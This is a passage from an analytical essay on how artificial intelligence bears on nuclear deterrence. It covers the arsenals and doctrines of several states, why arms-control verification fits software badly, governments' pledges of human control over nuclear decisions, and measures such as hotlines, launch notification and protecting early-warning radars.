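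Software also changes much faster than nuclear forces. A missile submarine that a government orders today may still be on patrol in the 2070s, so its designers have to guess what tracking software will be able to do by then. Cautious planners will hedge against software that doesn't exist yet. They may use cheap decoys and jammers or an expensive new kind of missile.

A May 2024 paper cited by Su and colleagues argues that the United States should put long-range missiles on lorries because AI, quantum computing, better sensors and autonomous vehicles might one day expose its submarines. The paper comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, but Washington has not adopted the proposal. The United States has the most survivable submarine force in the world, and Stefanick's modelling of submarine searches suggests that it will stay hard to find.

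### What has driven the changes so far

SIPRI put China's arsenal at 320 warheads in 2020, and it has since nearly doubled to 620. In 2022 the Pentagon projected that it would reach about 1,500 by 2035 if China kept building at the same pace. To get there, China would now have to add roughly 90 warheads a year. It added about 100 a year in 2023 and 2024 but only about 20 in 2025, so 1,500 now looks more like an upper limit than a likely total.

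Chinese experts were worried about AI before most of this growth. In 2018 two researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that technology for tracking mobile launchers would, "once it reaches maturity", threaten China's and Russia's ability to retaliate, according to Su and colleagues. But they treated it as a future problem, whereas American missile defences and precise conventional weapons already existed. China had objected to American missile defences for years before the United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty that limited them.

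In 2021 researchers found in satellite images that China was digging more than 300 new missile silos. Silos do nothing to hide missiles, so better tracking alone does not explain them well. They make more sense if China wants to force an attacker to use up hundreds of warheads, or if it intends to launch its own missiles on warning of an attack. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, said in 2020 that China could retaliate "before the enemy's nuclear weapons land". Politics probably matters too, since a larger arsenal would make American nuclear threats less believable in a war over Taiwan and would suit a government that wants to rank with the other two great powers. AI could account for part of China's worry about its mobile missiles, but the build-up would probably have happened without it.

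Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine listed a reliable warning of a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for nuclear use. The version that President Putin approved on 19 November 2024 added a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons across Russia's border. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear-armed state as a joint attack by both. Putin had announced the changes in September, while Ukraine was asking for permission to fire Western missiles deep into Russia, and he signed the document two days after Washington was reported to have agreed.

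The timing of Russia's revised nuclear doctrine suggests a threat aimed at Ukraine's suppliers. Drones matter in the doctrine because of their numbers and range rather than AI, since most of those that hit Russia followed preset routes. The new wording on drones crossing the border is also a poor fit for the most damaging drone attack, Operation Spider's Web, in which the drones took off from trucks inside Russia. Russia could have invoked another clause, on attacks against sites that its nuclear retaliation depends on. It did not use nuclear weapons, so its response did not match its lower declared threshold.

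Pakistan has developed a medium-range missile that can carry several warheads. It first tested the missile in January 2017 and said then that it was a response to missile defence, although Pakistani analysts cited by Su and colleagues link it to Indian missile defences that use AI. India now keeps some of its Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which lets crews store them with the warheads already attached. It has also reportedly negotiated to buy long-range warning radars from Russia. Some analysts think that India is preparing to launch on warning, which would be hard to reconcile with its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. India has to consider China's growing arsenal as well as Pakistan's, so AI is again a small part of the explanation for these changes.

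The May 2025 conflict with India could change this, since Pakistan had less than a minute to assess an incoming BrahMos cruise missile. Pakistan's best-known public response was more conventional, a new army command for non-nuclear missiles announced in August 2025. The command might let Pakistan answer the next Indian strike without nuclear threats, although an enemy may struggle to tell its missiles from nuclear ones.

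North Korea's 2022 law, which provides for automatic retaliation, also allows nuclear use if the government judges that an attack on its leaders is imminent. South Korea had announced in 2016 that it would target the North's leadership in response to a nuclear attack, and American and South Korean aircraft practise precision strikes together. These threats are enough to explain the law without AI. Kim Jong Un has shown more interest in AI as a weapon than as a threat, and in March 2025 he called for AI and drones to be given priority.

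As far as outsiders can tell, AI has not been the main reason for a change in any of these states' nuclear forces. Missile defence, accurate conventional weapons and particular political disputes came first, and AI mostly makes existing fears worse. That could change quickly if a government demonstrated that it could track mobile missiles continuously.

### Why arms control fits AI badly

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Each side could check the other because silos, submarines and bombers are large enough for satellites to photograph. Inspectors could also visit up to 18 times a year, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. According to the Associated Press' *Trump,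 Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, which has little incentive to accept limits while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads.

New START was workable because of properties that software lacks. Satellite photographs can't show whether a drone is autonomous or remotely controlled. A government can copy a program onto 10,000 machines overnight, and it can install a new version after inspectors leave, so passing an inspection doesn't guarantee compliance the next day.

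Inspecting a target-recognition program would also be dangerous for its owner, because inspectors would have to run it to find out what it can do, and a rival who has run it knows which decoys fool it. New START inspectors, by contrast, could count warheads under a cover without learning their design. Inspectors could instead compare digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters a single character of a program. A match would prove that the inspected machine carried the version both sides had agreed on, but not how that version behaves in a war or what the other machines carry.

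Governments could try to limit the hardware that AI works through. Radar satellites, orbital interceptors and launchers can all be counted, and a cap on them would restrict what better software could achieve against a nuclear force. But radar satellites that could help to track missile lorries also track tanks and map floods, so armies and companies would resist a cap on them. Orbital interceptors are better candidates because they have one purpose and few are in place.

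AI could help verify limits on warheads and launchers, for example by searching satellite images for undeclared silos. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) encourages research on such uses. However, a program that is good at finding undeclared launchers is also good at finding targets for an attack, so a state that relies on hiding its nuclear forces may not want such programs to improve.

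### What governments have promised

With treaties out of reach, governments have made political promises, mostly about keeping people in control of nuclear weapons.

| Date | Who | Commitment | What was written down |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Britain, France, United States | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | A joint paper for a treaty conference |
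| September 2024 | About 60 states, including Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States | Human control and involvement in nuclear decisions | A non-binding "Blueprint for Action" |
| November 2024 | China, United States | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's account of the meeting |
| September 2026 | China, United States | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | An American announcement |
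| 19 November 2026 | China, United States | Human involvement in major military actions that use AI | Nothing in any statement released after the talks |
| 19 November 2026 | China, Russia, United States | A dialogue on reducing nuclear risks | A joint statement without concrete steps |

The promise of human control over nuclear weapons that Britain, France and the United States made in 2022 is broader than the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024. The 2022 promise covers actions that inform a decision to use the weapons, so it arguably applies to software that filters radar data or drafts a president's briefing. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have made neither promise, although Su and colleagues find broad support for human control among Russian experts and retired Indian officers.

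In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they ensure this. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Those opposed were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that all the nuclear weapon states either opposed the resolution or abstained.

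Britain and France voted against a UN resolution that quoted their own pledge with approval. They may have objected because it demanded control over every communications link, which goes well beyond what they had promised, and because publishing the details could help an enemy. The United States has objected to the forum as well as the content. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation rejected a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime". The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. In October 2026 it told the same UN committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

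Other forums have made no more progress. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes. In November, more than 120 countries agreed to spend two more years discussing rules for autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) attributes this to opposition from arms producers. On 4 December, 75 states that have renounced nuclear weapons called for human control over the nuclear weapons of other states, but all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted their conference.

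The remaining option is talks between the great powers. Axios reported in September 2026 that Washington and Beijing would open a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found that no written statement from the talks included this point. China's news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

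Those commitments differ, because Xi's words could apply to a chatbot, while Bessent's apply only to major military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has defined "major" or explained how it would monitor the other. The next official could also easily reinterpret a promise that exists mainly in a television interview. The promise may still be useful, because it gives diplomats in the new dialogue something to ask about.

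The same day, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint statement that repeated the 1985 formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". None of the key points listed in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) concerns AI. The new dialogue on nuclear risks will have few recent talks to build on. The United States last held formal talks with China on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and it ended its stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The Arms Control Association also notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it joins any negotiations. He may have been showing flexibility, or he may have left the demand out because the speech was short.

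### What "human control" leaves open

Military writers distinguish a person "in the loop", who must approve an action before it happens, from a person "on the loop", who watches and can stop it. The nuclear promises don't specify which role the person must have, who the person is, what information they must see or how much time they must have to think.

A government could run a system like the Soviet Perimeter, which left the last step to an officer in a bunker, and still satisfy the wording Biden and Xi agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It could also do so if software discarded some radar tracks, estimated a 95 per cent chance of attack and gave a president one minute to choose between two options. The automated threat in the Estonia experiment would not satisfy the wording, because nobody makes a decision after the system is switched on.

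A more useful promise would set rules for specific functions. Governments could agree that no warning reaches a leader based on only one type of sensor, that a trained officer can see the data behind any software assessment, and that software never shortens the time set aside for a decision. They should also not punish officers who reject a machine's warning. Stanislav Petrov was reprimanded for failing to keep his logbook properly on the night he judged a Soviet missile alarm to be false.

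Governments may prefer a vague commitment to human control of nuclear weapons because it hides their procedures from enemies and leaves room to adopt new technology. Vagueness also makes agreement easier, and China and the United States might have agreed on nothing in 2024 if they had first had to define "control". But such a commitment permits almost every system now in use, so it restrains governments little. Its main effect is to rule out a fully automatic launch, which few governments want.

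### Hotlines, notification and protected targets

Rules about behaviour avoid most verification problems because nobody has to inspect software. At the November summit, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Moscow and Washington have had a hotline since 1963, and India and Pakistan used theirs on 10 May 2025, when Pakistan's head of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart and they agreed to stop firing.

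A hotline is less useful when a leader receives a sudden warning of attack. A rival will deny that it is attacking whether or not it is, so a denial alone shouldn't change the leader's estimate. The denial becomes informative if the rival also does something an attacker would avoid, such as sending its launchers back to base where satellites can watch them. The rival may also refuse the call, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart tried to reach him after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

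Advance notice of missile launches prevents some false alarms. The United States and Russia notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and India and Pakistan have had a similar agreement on tests since 2005. That agreement did not apply in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile that landed in Pakistan, because it covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles and the BrahMos is a cruise missile. India took two days to admit the mistake, and Pakistan complained that nobody had used the hotline.

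Launch notices also have to reach radar crews. In January 1995 Norway told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the message never got to the Russian radar crews, and a warning about the launch reached President Yeltsin. AI could help modestly by comparing every detected launch with a list of announced ones. Governments could add large exercises with autonomous ships and aircraft to the list, since rivals might otherwise mistake them for the start of a war. Notification takes little effort and reveals little, so it is probably the easiest of these measures to agree on.

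Limits on attacking nuclear command systems would address a more serious danger. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of sites every January. The agreement protects reactors and fuel plants, but not command centres or warning radars. A similar agreement among the great powers could cover early-warning radars and satellites, whose positions are already known. Including command bunkers would be harder, because an enemy could use the list to target them if the agreement failed, and each side might move ordinary headquarters into the protected sites.

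Compliance would be easier to judge than with software, because a destroyed radar is visible from space. A cyberattack may not be, however, and an intruder who is only spying can look like one preparing to cut a communications link. A state under invasion might also refuse to sign. Ukraine, for example, had military reasons to attack the Russian warning radar at Armavir.

Two nuclear-armed rivals have a selfish reason to accept a rule against attacking each other's early-warning radars, because a government that loses its warning system in a crisis will tend to assume the worst. An attacker who wanted only a conventional victory would gain little from making its opponent fear a nuclear strike. But once both sides had agreed to the rule, an attack on a radar would look much more like the beginning of a first strike, so a stray drone or a targeting error could do more harm than it would without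 the agreement.
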